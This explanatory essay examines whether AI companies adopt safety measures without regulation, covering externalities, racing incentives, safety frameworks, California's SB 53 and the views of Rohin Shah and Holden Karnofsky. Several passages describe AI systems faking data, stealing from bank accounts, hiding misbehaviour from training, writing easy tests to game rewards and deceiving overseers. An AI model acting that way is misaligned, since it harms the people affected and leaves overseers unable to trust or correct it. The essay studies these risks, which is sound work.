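# Whether AI companies will adopt safety measures voluntarily when governments are unlikely to regulate them

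## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI companies train models at or near the highest current capability. Most of the leading ones are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models. US companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30, according to The Next Web (2026). The American lead in quality is small, though. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competition, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

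No US federal statute governs the safety of these models, and the bills that would do so "have yet to become law", according to a summary of Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Much of what an American company does to keep its AI from hurting people is therefore voluntary. Will companies adopt expensive safety measures when the government is unlikely to require them?

A safety measure is anything a company does to make harm from its AI less likely or less severe. It is voluntary if no law requires it when the company adopts it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, includes testing a system during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that fails a high standard of safety. Companies do some of these things without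 any law, so a general answer of "yes, they will" is true but nearly useless. A more useful answer sorts the measures by who wants them and what a company gives up by adopting them.

### Three kinds of safety measure

Customers pay for some safety. A bank that offers its account holders an AI model wants correct answers and filters that stop the model from writing abuse or explaining how to forge a cheque. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people would not pay much for. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety-first positioning reassures corporate buyers that its models carry less risk than competitors' models. An earlier Fortune profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credited the same focus with helping the company win over big business.

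This works only for safety problems that buyers can detect. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex machine-learning models. A firm soon notices if its AI model gets invoices wrong, but it can't easily tell that the same model would help a stranger plan an attack on a water utility, and it has little reason to pay extra for a version that would refuse.

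Other measures take little work, but customers hardly see them. The standard example is publishing test results. Anthropic and several rivals release system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its capabilities, the safety tests the company ran and the risks it found. Once a company has run the tests, writing them up is easy, though a frank account gives critics and plaintiffs material to use against it. Most people who use the model will presumably never open the card. A measure that takes so little work is easy to adopt but also easy to neglect. In 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The finding appears in the opening section of the law, which AGORA's online archive of AI legislation lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

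Other measures slow a company down or weaken its market position, and mainly protect people who are not its customers. Delaying a release is the clearest case. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals, so a company that holds back a finished model for two months gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. If it delays because criminals could use the model to break into hospital computer systems, most of the people it protects have never bought anything from it. How much the company loses depends on how much being first is worth, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers.

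Another safety measure is securing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. A company has selfish reasons to keep its weights from competitors, but defending them against a foreign intelligence service takes much stronger security, and the extra protection probably does more for the public than for the company's sales.

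The third example is sharing information about risks with rivals. A company that discovers a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to bypass its safeguards) and tells its competitors has done part of their security work for free. Some of this sharing happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes as the first of its kind. A year later the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking for clearer frameworks and protections to "enable and incentivize" such sharing, which suggests that voluntary sharing had not gone as far as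 the Forum wanted.

The dispute over voluntary safety is mostly about these costly measures that benefit outsiders. Hardly anyone doubts that a company will fix a product that is losing it customers. But customers could start paying for some of the measures that protect outsiders. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. If large buyers began to insist on proof of weight security, for example, they would be paying for a measure that now mainly protects others.

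### Who bears the cost

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the company that causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. Their AI example is software that estimates whether a defendant is dangerous enough to hold before trial. If the software is biased, the harm falls on defendants rather than on the court that bought it. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will spend too little on preventing this sort of harm, because the benefit of prevention goes to other people.

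A company that causes harm usually bears some of the cost itself. Here, the "returned share" means the fraction of a harm's total cost that the company causing it bears. If a bakery's van does $1,000 of damage to a neighbour's fence and the bakery pays $300, the returned share is 30%. An AI company may bear its share through lawsuits, fines, lost sales or a damaged reputation.

The returned share affects which safety measures a profit-seeking company will adopt. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by an amount *p*. The measure is worth *p* × *H* to society, but only *r* × *p* × *H* to a company with returned share *r*. To use invented figures, if the harm is $1 billion and the measure makes it one percentage point less likely, the measure is worth $10 million to society and $2 million to a company with a returned share of 20%. If the measure costs $5 million, a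 company that looks only at profit will not adopt it, even though it is worth twice its cost to society. The company would profit from the measure only if its returned share exceeded 50%.

Two things complicate this picture. First, a harm can be so large that it reaches the company too. Askell and colleagues note that companies will not treat a failure that hits a large part of the population as an externality if it also harms them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight. People who expect companies to adopt safety measures out of self-interest rely heavily on that possibility. Second, companies consist of people, some of whom care whether they hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if profit were their only motive, but they call this a worst case that they do not find plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can make them behave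 this way.

Even a company that would bear much of the cost of an accident may hold back on safety if its rivals do. A collective-action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating. When one person at a concert stands up to see better, others stand too, until nobody sees any better than before. Similarly, each AI company would prefer that all of them tested thoroughly, but fears being second to market if it alone does so. Such problems can benefit the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the example of a price war, which hurts every seller but helps every buyer. Companies can also solve a collective-action problem while still competing. OpenAI's 2019 summary used "cooperation" to mean that developers take proper precautions, which they are more likely to do if they trust their competitors to do the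 same.

Self-regulation, in which an industry or a company writes and enforces its own rules, is one way to build that trust. For example, an amateur football league regulates itself when it writes a code of conduct and suspends players who break it. Enforcement matters as much as the code, because players could ignore the rules if the league never suspended anyone.

AI companies have so far regulated themselves mainly through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A ski resort does something similar when it announces before the season the wind speed at which it will close the lifts, so that it makes the decision without a queue of paying skiers waiting. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, counted twelve companies with one in December 2025 (*Common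 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve policies included safeguards for models in use, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight, or two-thirds, set conditions for halting development.

### Adopted freely, under threat, or by law

A company may adopt a safety measure that no law requires because it thinks the government might impose rules if companies do not act. This prospect is called a regulatory threat. It can influence companies without being certain, but it has to be believable.

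The threat of regulation quickly became more believable in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a legislature without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Seven weeks later Democrats won both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought that voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, though it was unclear how lawmakers would do so. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A company that tightened its controls that November therefore had reasons to do so that it would not have had in the summer.

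If a company delays a release when no regulation is in prospect, that is some evidence that companies will take care without the threat of it. The same delay while a committee is drafting a bill may only be a response to that threat. Both delays are voluntary, since no law required either, and from outside they can look identical. The White House Accord, an agreement on internal controls and outside audits that six US companies signed in September 2026, is hard to interpret for this reason. No statute compelled the companies to sign, but they made their commitments to a government that could have asked for more.

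A law can also require a measure that companies first adopted voluntarily, as happened with safety frameworks. The first company put one into practice in September 2023, when no law required it. According to METR, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

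One reason Anthropic (2025) gave for supporting the bill was that, without it, competition might increasingly tempt companies to cut their safety work and disclose less. This is a notable admission from a company known for voluntary safety measures. But Anthropic also had an interest in the bill, since it already did most of what the bill required and stood to lose little if its rivals had to do the same.

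Even under California's law, companies still largely decide how much safety to aim for. The law requires a company to describe its danger thresholds and safeguards, but lets the company decide where the thresholds lie. A company may also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. When the law took effect, Anthropic welcomed it and correctly said that companies could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly", though they can still do so publicly. Anthropic now keeps both a compliance framework for the law and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law does.

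### Three views

Three positions recur on what companies will do with that freedom, though people don't always fit neatly into one. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Dario Amodei grew concerned while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. He went on to co-found Anthropic, which he now runs, and which is a bet that safety can win in the same market.

Some people expect companies to fix safety problems voluntarily, because unaddressed harm hurts both the company and the world it does business in. Others expect competition to prevent this, because a company that spends time and money protecting strangers falls behind competitors that don't. A third group holds that self-regulation can work, but only under conditions that we can specify in advance and then look for in the AI industry.

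## The case that companies will fix safety problems in their own interest

People who expect companies to look after safety without a law usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Unsafe AI is a defective product, and companies lose money on defective products.
2. AI becomes more capable gradually, so small failures come before large ones.
3. Developers notice the small failures and repair what caused them.
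4. A catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it as well as everyone else, so the company has its own reasons to prevent one.
5. Companies will therefore do much of the necessary safety work voluntarily.

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI model to take bookings, and the model promises guests free nights that don't exist. The guests complain, the hotel passes the complaints on to the developer, and the developer fixes the model to avoid losing the contract. A few years later, the same developer sells models that run a hotel's whole finance department, and it avoids the mistakes it made with the booking model. If the argument is right, by the time companies can build models capable of terrible damage, they will have learned enough from earlier mistakes to prevent it.

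Companies can come under pressure when customers leave, courts award damages, insurers raise their prices or refuse cover, investors sell, or staff quit. A company probably bears a very different share of the losses when its AI invents an offer of a free hotel night than when its AI is used to attack a power grid.

The weak version of this argument is that companies fix the problems their customers notice, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong version is that they also prevent rare catastrophes, including kinds that have never happened and that would mostly hurt people who aren't customers. The strong version holds only if progress is gradual, repairs fix the cause of a failure, and companies act on dangers they have never experienced. Even thousands of fixes to routine problems, such as booking errors, are little evidence for it.

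### Customers, reputation and self-policing

Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Anthropic's president making the argument from customer demand: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" That is surely true, but customers don't want a slower or more expensive product either, and her remark supports only the weak claim. Anthropic evidently doesn't think the market is enough, since it backed California's safety law.

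Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a reputational reason why Google and Meta had not released anything like ChatGPT. When public demos have major flaws, he wrote, "established companies have less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups". This plausibly explains why a famous brand makes a company cautious, but the caution did not last. Fast Company Middle East, which quotes the remark, reports that in less than a year ChatGPT had started a race among these companies. Meta joined it with Llama 2, which the magazine considered arguably riskier than anyone else's release.

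LeCun has also compared AI with aircraft. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he predicted that engineers would build guardrails into future systems and reduce the risk to the level of air travel through careful engineering and regulation. The comparison supports his confidence in engineers more than it supports the idea that companies can manage without a law, because aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before an airliner carries passengers.

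One commenter on *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, paraphrased LeCun's view as "we'd definitely stop if this was unsafe". The commenter distinguished believing that there is no threat from believing that companies will see a threat and stop. Anyone who believes companies will stop should want good ways to measure the danger, and institutions that can slow development if the danger is large.

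President Trump told journalists on 29 September 2026 that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He did not say why they have to. He may have meant that accidents are bad for business, which is the self-interest argument. But he may equally have been describing a response to the threat of regulation. He and the companies' leaders had just signed the White House Accord, which says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and he planned to appoint someone to oversee it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, also quoted in the article, rejected self-policing. He argued that racing leads developers to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American public, and that only liability, regulation and an end to the race would change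 this.

### Rohin Shah's 90%

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, has defended the strong claim in much more detail. AGI is AI that can do most of what people can do, and alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2019, when Shah was a PhD student at Berkeley, the research group AI Impacts asked him how likely things were to go well by default. *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) gives his answer as an "extremely rough" 90%.

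That number is the probability that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of goals that are not ours. It does not cover people who deliberately use AI to kill, or any disaster that leaves survivors. Shah also assumed that longtermists would do nothing more about the problem. Longtermists give great weight to the welfare of future generations, and many of them fund or carry out research on AI catastrophes. In Shah's scenario, existing safety research remains available, conscientious AI researchers keep their jobs, and governments keep their powers, so the figure is not a forecast of what companies would do without regulation.

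Shah gave the 90% figure before adjusting for what other researchers believed, and he said it felt far too confident for a question about the future. It still leaves a 10% chance of extinction, which Shah has spent his career trying to reduce.

His main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. He expected AI systems to fail in ways that fell short of extinction before they could fail in ways that caused it, and he expected researchers to learn from the smaller failures. He thought a system twice as capable as a human would come before one three times as capable, and that one before a system four times as capable, even if the steps followed each other quickly. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70% or more, though he trusted this figure even less because he found such a world hard to picture. Most of his optimism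 therefore depends on the second premise in the list above.

He also thought more powerful systems would become easier to understand, because they would come to use many of the concepts that people use. For example, researchers might find a part of a model that responds when one person in a conversation is deceiving another. He expected future systems to be more like a jumble of habits, as in humans, and doubted that they would consist of a single goal attached to a general ability to achieve goals, as many classic arguments for catastrophe describe them. He admitted that this last point mostly weakened the case for danger and did little to show that AI would be safe.

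AI Impacts asked whether competition might push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Shah thought this was "somewhat untrue", because extinction is worse than losing a race. A country can threaten to use nuclear weapons only on its rival, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill its developer too. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to build AGI would win everything, Shah would be only "a bit worried".

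His reasoning is most persuasive for extinction, because no developer would survive it. It is weaker for terrible disasters that the company would survive. If criminals used a model to shut down a city's hospitals, the developer's staff and shareholders would probably be fine. Self-interest may therefore protect the public best against product faults that annoy customers and against extinction, and less well against harms between those extremes that fall mainly on strangers.

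### Fixing the cause or hiding the symptom

The strong claim also depends on what developers do after they notice a failure. Shah expected them to fix the underlying problem rather than just "hack around it", though he knew that several people would disagree with him on this point.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how the step could fail in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. His invented story begins with customer-service models that give false information, insult people or explain how to do something illegal. Their developers recreate these situations in training, penalise the bad answers and reward better ones. The problems become much rarer, and some observers announce that "the market takes care of it". Up to this point the story fits the weak claim.

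Later in the story, AI systems do scientific research and manage money. Some fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones. Others, told to make a profit, break into people's bank accounts. The companies respond as they did before, by training against the bad behaviour, and the number of known incidents falls again. But training can penalise only the thefts that somebody discovers, so it might produce either a system that doesn't steal or one that steals only when nobody will find out. Karnofsky compares the second kind of system to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he looked unusually clean while officials disqualified his rivals for theirs.

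Karnofsky includes an argument between two people at an AI company. One has a chart that shows incidents almost disappearing as the models become more powerful. The other replies that cleverer models may be better at not getting caught. The chart would look the same whether the models misbehaved less or hid it better, and the company's researchers can't yet read a model's internal workings well enough to tell which is happening.

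Karnofsky does not claim that events will follow his story. He says that his case for worrying about AI systems with dangerous goals is nowhere near watertight, and that such systems may turn out to be "pretty much a non-issue". His objection is still serious. A company could respond quickly and sincerely to every failure it notices and still leave the cause in place, because it judges its repairs by whether it stops noticing failures.

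Shah had answered a similar worry in 2019, when AI Impacts asked him whether developers might overlook what was wrong with a system and then build a bigger one. As evidence that researchers go beyond quick patches, he cited the large amount of research that followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept their systems in use in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. That approach is reasonable for a harm that society can live with while the research continues, but it would not work for one that society can't survive even once, so the example gives little support to the strong claim.

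Shah also expected that an AI system would have to deceive people to cause extinction, and that researchers would catch earlier, clumsier attempts at deception. He thought that if a system withheld information, someone would ask why and investigate. He conceded that he had no particular argument to rule out people failing to recognise the deception, but he found it strange to suppose that nobody would see any sign of it.

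Shah returned to the subject in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, released in 2026. According to its host, Robert Wiblin, they recorded it on 4 December 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI systems broke into outside networks. Shah still expected developers to foresee many of the problems and act on them. He accepted that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at behaving badly, and said that safety methods would have to work against that strategy too. But he said researchers could already study some of the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise a system that is more capable than its supervisors.

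The interview also describes a method that avoids part of Karnofsky's problem because it does not depend on catching the bad behaviour. Suppose an AI model has to write software and the tests that check it. If training rewards the final result, the model can learn to write easy tests that bad software will pass. Shah's team found a way to train on the two steps separately. The model's reward for its tests depends on how good they look to a supervisor, not on whether the software later succeeds. Writing easy tests then brings no advantage, even if the supervisor would never have spotted the trick.

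This method fixes the cause, which shows that companies can do more than penalise whatever they catch. However, it also discourages some brilliant plans, because a supervisor who doesn't understand a plan may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or a clever cheat. Shah thought it plausible that companies would use the method for their leading models, but he did not say that any already did.

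Two of his other remarks make the strong claim harder to defend. The good behaviour of current models does little to reassure him, because his original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, which don't exist yet. Although he expects capabilities to grow smoothly between models, he thinks a model's tendency to do harm could change a lot from one version to the next, since small changes late in training can have large effects. A developer that relies on small warnings may therefore get fewer of them than it expects.

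### Companies that care but seem apathetic

Even when researchers know how to fix a problem, the company has to find time to do it. Shah told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI often think of the companies as adversaries, and would do better to think of them as apathetic. He means that a company can only do so much at once. He does believe the companies care. Google DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since before he joined, and nobody forced it to.

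A model such as Google's Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running fast, speaking many languages and behaving safely. When engineers change the training to improve one of these, they often unexpectedly make another worse. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and each takes a long time. Shah advises outsiders who want a company to adopt a safety measure to explain exactly what the company should do and to show that the measure won't damage anything else it cares about.

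When Google needs to react quickly to a problem in a released model, it mostly adjusts filters outside the model instead of changing the weights. Engineers can aim these filters at particular requests and update them easily, but Shah acknowledged that they can't solve every problem. This makes Karnofsky's worry more plausible in one respect, because busy, well-meaning people will often choose the quick fix, which usually leaves the model unchanged.

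Jailbreaks illustrate how such a company sets its priorities. For some time, critics said that the ease of jailbreaking showed that companies couldn't control their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind had not tried to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious concern. It began to try once the models improved. An optimist can fairly say that the company acted when the danger became real. But this approach works only if the company judges the danger correctly and leaves itself enough time to respond.

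Shah said that companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can. He thinks it is a mistake to require all safety tests just before release, because companies would then have a strong incentive to make the tests quick. For dangerous capabilities, Google sets its alarm thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so it may rely on tests of an earlier model or tests from a month before. Before every launch, it checks whether the model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and Shah said that bad enough results would stop the launch. Relying on earlier tests for dangerous capabilities is reasonable if capabilities grow smoothly. This approach also means that the harms most likely to reach users on the first day are checked closest to launch.

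Shah's team advises on releases but can't block them. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with the advice, his decision stands. Shah dislikes the idea that a safety team needs a veto, because he thinks its job is to give decision-makers the right information. He would pass a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training and could recommend against a launch. Staff can influence a company through such a channel, but it protects the public only as far as the company's leaders want it to. Staff may become more concerned about safety as AI improves. When Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety, almost all named an advance in capabilities, such as GPT-4.

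### Promises and outside checks

Although Shah trusts companies this much, he does not welcome their written promises. He defines a commitment as a statement that a company will do something in the future and won't change its mind, and he objects to commitments partly because researchers do change their minds. Two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards removing it. A model trained on a lot of text about malicious AI might imitate the behaviour described, and a model trained on descriptions of its developers' safety measures might find it easier to evade them. A company that had promised to include such text would now have to break its promise or do something its own researchers considered harmful.

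Shah's larger objection is that commitments don't work, because a company that announces one in a blog post can get out of it later. His example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version used the word "commit" freely, and later versions softened much of that language. Shah approved of the changes and thought the strong wording had been the mistake. Wiblin notes that after the interview was recorded, Anthropic released a third version that mostly dropped the term. Shah finds Google's statements easier to trust because Google is reluctant to promise anything. He works for Google, though he was speaking for himself. It is also harder for the public to hold a company to account when it makes few promises.

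Wiblin suggested that some promises must be safe to make, such as a promise to give qualified outside evaluators access to a company's models. Shah agreed that such promises are better but thought even they could backfire. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon produce dangerous information, and an outside evaluator may not protect it as well as Google does. Shah would rather people judged companies by what they are doing now.

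For that, Shah wanted outside evaluators with enough access to learn the details, who would publish their findings with sensitive parts removed. They could adjust their judgements as the research changes, which a written rule can't do, and they would not share the biases of people inside a company. He wasn't sure that the politics of the time would allow this, so he suggested scorecards as a substitute. His favourite was AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs more or less alone and which rates companies on how well they guard against extreme risks, though Shah could not yet say that it was useful. If companies came to accept such a scorecard as fair, he thought, they might compete to advertise themselves as the safest. The scorecard would show customers safety measures they can't otherwise see, and so extend the weak claim to dangers it doesn't normally cover.

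Shah's ideal goes well beyond a scorecard. Wiblin described how the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England employ experts who monitor banks' books and constantly discuss emerging risks with the banks, and Shah said this was almost exactly what he would want for AI. He also prefers industry-wide standards to measures that one company takes alone, because he thinks the standards last longer, and he would be shocked if advanced AI created no problems that needed government action. Karnofsky, who is much more worried than Shah, also wants common standards. He compares them to the Clean Air Act, arguing that nobody expects a manufacturer to voluntarily delay its products while it works out how to pollute less.

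## The case that competition stops companies from taking enough care

Karnofsky's comparison with pollution contains most of the argument against relying on self-interest. A factory that fits filters while its rivals don't has higher costs than they do, and on this view a careful AI company is in the same position. The AI company may be even worse off, because safety work also takes time and the company may be trying to release its model before its rivals.

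### Why other industries take more care

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is most likely because companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers, courts and regulators together make a certain level of care worthwhile, and companies compete above that level.

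They expect customers, courts and regulators to put less pressure on AI companies. Customers can rarely tell how safe a model is. The developer may not know either, since nobody can test every possible input or fully explain a neural network's decisions. An overconfident company may therefore take too little care without meaning to. Courts struggle with harms that are spread thinly, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, because it is hard to hold any one company responsible. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies that dislike one country's rules can often move to another.

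Rapid progress would make the problem worse. A court can punish a company for an accident only if the law has kept up with the technology and the courts still function after the accident. The paper was written before California's safety law, but that law still lets companies set their own danger thresholds.

Askell and colleagues argue that a company certain to be first would still invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to. A company with close rivals invests less. If one developer drops a month of testing to release sooner, the others become less likely to be first, so they drop a month too. They all end up in roughly the positions they started in, but with riskier products. In theory, this race to the bottom can continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

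The argument assumes that being first is very valuable, which may not be true. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to release AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar, but that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer might, for instance, wait to see what goes wrong when a rival's AI models run hospital pharmacies.

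### A worked example

Suppose two AI companies are about to release similar models, and each can finish its safety tests or cut them short. If both finish, each earns 10 (all figures are illustrative). If only one cuts its tests short, it reaches the market first and earns 14, while its rival earns 4. If both cut their tests short, neither gets a lead, and each earns 8 because customers are warier of both products.

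Cutting the tests short also adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs society 100, so the expected cost is 10. The company that cut its tests pays only its returned share, *r*, of that cost, or 10*r*.

Cutting corners raises a company's earnings by 4 whatever its rival does, from 10 to 14 if the rival is careful and from 4 to 8 if the rival cuts corners too. Cutting corners therefore pays whenever 10*r* is less than 4, which means the returned share, *r*, is below 0.4.

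| What the companies do | Earnings before accidents | Net earnings if *r* = 0.2 | Net earnings if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one cuts corners | 14 for the corner-cutter, 4 for its rival | 12 and 4 | 9 and 4 |
| Both cut corners | 8 each | 6 each | 3 each |

At a returned share of 0.2, both companies cut corners and net 6 each, although they could have netted 10 each. Outsiders bear 80% of the expected cost of two possible accidents, or 16, which is more than the 12 the companies net together. At a returned share of 0.5, both companies finish their tests without needing an agreement.

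A larger advantage from releasing first also gives companies more reason to cut corners. If customers barely notice who released first, a lone corner-cutter might earn 11 and its careful rival 7. The gain from cutting corners is then 1, the threshold falls to 0.1, and companies with a returned share of 0.2 finish their tests. If the lone corner-cutter instead earns 16 and its rival 2, the gain is 6 and the threshold rises to 0.6, so even companies with a returned share of 0.5 cut corners.

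People who hold the first two views can accept the same arithmetic, but much of their disagreement is about these two quantities. Those who expect companies to fix safety problems voluntarily tend to think that most of the harm comes back to the company and that a short lead is worth little, while those who expect competition to prevent this tend to think the opposite. The first group may also be thinking of harms like billing errors, and the second of harms like attacks on hospitals. A later section covers real estimates of the share of harm that comes back to the company.

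A company can't lose more than it has, so it may bear only a small share of the cost of a very large accident. Suppose an accident would cost society 1,000, but the company would be bankrupt after losing 30. The company would bear at most 3% of the cost. If cutting corners creates a 10% chance of the accident, the company's expected loss is 3, which is less than the 4 it gains, so it cuts corners even though the accident is ten times as bad as before. Askell and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if its losses can't exceed its ability to pay.

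### Five things that make cooperation likelier

In the worked example, whether the companies trust each other doesn't matter, because each company's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. But suppose a lone corner-cutter earns 12 before accidents instead of 14, and the returned share is 0.3. A company with a careful rival then nets 10 if it takes care and 9 if it doesn't. With a careless rival, it nets 4 if it takes care and 5 if it doesn't. It does best by copying its rival, but it has to guess what the rival will do. Taking care has the higher expected payoff if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to take care.

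Askell and colleagues use this kind of calculation to identify five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety.

- *High trust* means that a company is more confident that its rivals will take care. Two developers could let outside experts examine their test records, so that neither has to take the other's word for it.
- *Shared upside* means that companies gain more if they all take care. If hospitals would buy AI models only from an industry with a good safety record, every developer would benefit from keeping that record good.
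- *Low exposure* means that a company loses less if it takes care and its rivals don't. If developers worked together on a safety test that took two days instead of two months, a company that ran the test alone would hardly fall behind.
- *Low advantage* means that a company gains less by cutting corners while its rivals take care. A large fine for releasing an untested model could cancel the profit from releasing it early.
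- *Shared downside* means that companies lose more if none of them takes care. If a series of accidents would turn the public against all AI, every developer would have more to fear from a race.

Most of these would change a number in the worked example. For example, a fine would reduce the corner-cutter's 14, and a quicker test would raise its careful rival's 4.

A close contest makes cooperation harder, because each company has more to gain by cheating and more reason to suspect that the others will cheat. OpenAI tried to deal with this in its 2018 charter. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out, OpenAI worried there that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building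 AGI first. The promise could make losing less frightening, but only for companies that believe it and expect OpenAI to regard them as careful.

Companies also compete repeatedly, so a developer that cuts corners this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year. Askell and colleagues therefore think that examples in which companies compete only once, such as the one above, make cooperation look harder than it is. But if AI improves so quickly that a single release could decide which company wins, companies have less reason to worry about retaliation. They may also disagree about how much testing is enough, so that one company thinks it is keeping an agreement when a rival thinks it is breaking it.

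There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. But each unsafe choice also increased that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

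The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players in all three groups often chose the unsafe option. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and that players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. Unplanned findings are more likely to be flukes, and the 338 people in this analysis were not running companies. Still, the players bore the risk of a setback themselves, so the result is a small reason not to assume that a high returned share will always make people careful.

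### How much the advantage of being first might matter

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize for being first from the effect of ignoring harm to others. Gan's model has three companies that divide their computing power between research, customers and safety. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three. Each company takes account of its own potential losses, but not the losses its research might cause the other two. A company that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

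When the three companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule set the best pace for the three companies together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Gan then removes one cause of the race at a time. If speed no longer helps a company win the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. If the prize stays but each company takes into account all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls only to 33%. The prize therefore seems to matter more, though the two causes strengthen each other and the share due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule.

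Gan makes clear that these figures are illustrations. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the value of a head start so that the companies would race at that speed, so the model can't show that real companies race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the prize accounts for only 44% of the difference. The model also leaves out the public's losses, so even the common rule serves only the companies.

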